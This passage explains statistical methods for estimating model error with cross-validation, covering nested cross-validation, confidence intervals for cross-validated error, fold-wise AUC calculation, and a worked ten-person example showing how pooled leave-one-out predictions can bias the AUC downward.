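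Their solution is nested cross-validation, which repeats cross-validation within the data to estimate how far its results typically are from the true error. With ten folds, this means fitting a model with each of the 45 pairs of folds left out in turn. Repeating this with new random folds improves the estimate. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) extends the method to models of survival time, including their C-index, and *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) reduces the computing time.

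Bates and colleagues also prove that in ordinary linear regression, among samples with the same predictor values, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. A researcher who gets an unusually low cross-validated error therefore has no reason to think that their model is better than others built the same way. Cross-validation, the bootstrap and split samples all estimate the average error of such models. An interval for the final model can still have the right coverage, but only if it is wide enough to allow for the difference between that model's error and the average.

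In 2015, LeDell, Petersen and van der Laan published an interval for the AUC that requires no refitting beyond the cross-validation. They calculate the AUC within each fold, average the results, and derive the standard error from how much each person contributes to the average, much as the DeLong method does. Bates and colleagues describe this standard error as consistent, meaning that it approaches the correct value as the sample grows. It may still be inaccurate in small samples, where intervals are most likely to fail.

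Calculating the AUC within folds avoids pooling predictions across folds, which can make the AUC too low. Suppose an analyst leaves out one person at a time from the ten-person example and uses a model with no predictors, so each person's predicted risk is the event rate among the other nine. The two people with the event each get a risk of 1/9, because only one event remains when either is left out, and the other eight each get 2/9. Pooling these predictions gives an AUC of 0, although the model has no information about who will have the event. Austin and Steyerberg cite a study in which leaving out one person at a time gave c statistics that were systematically too low.

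The same ten predictions add up to 2, the number of events, so the cross-validated E/O ratio is exactly 1. With predictors in the model, the ratio would no longer be exactly 1, but it would usually stay close because the event rate in each model is estimated from people in the same study.
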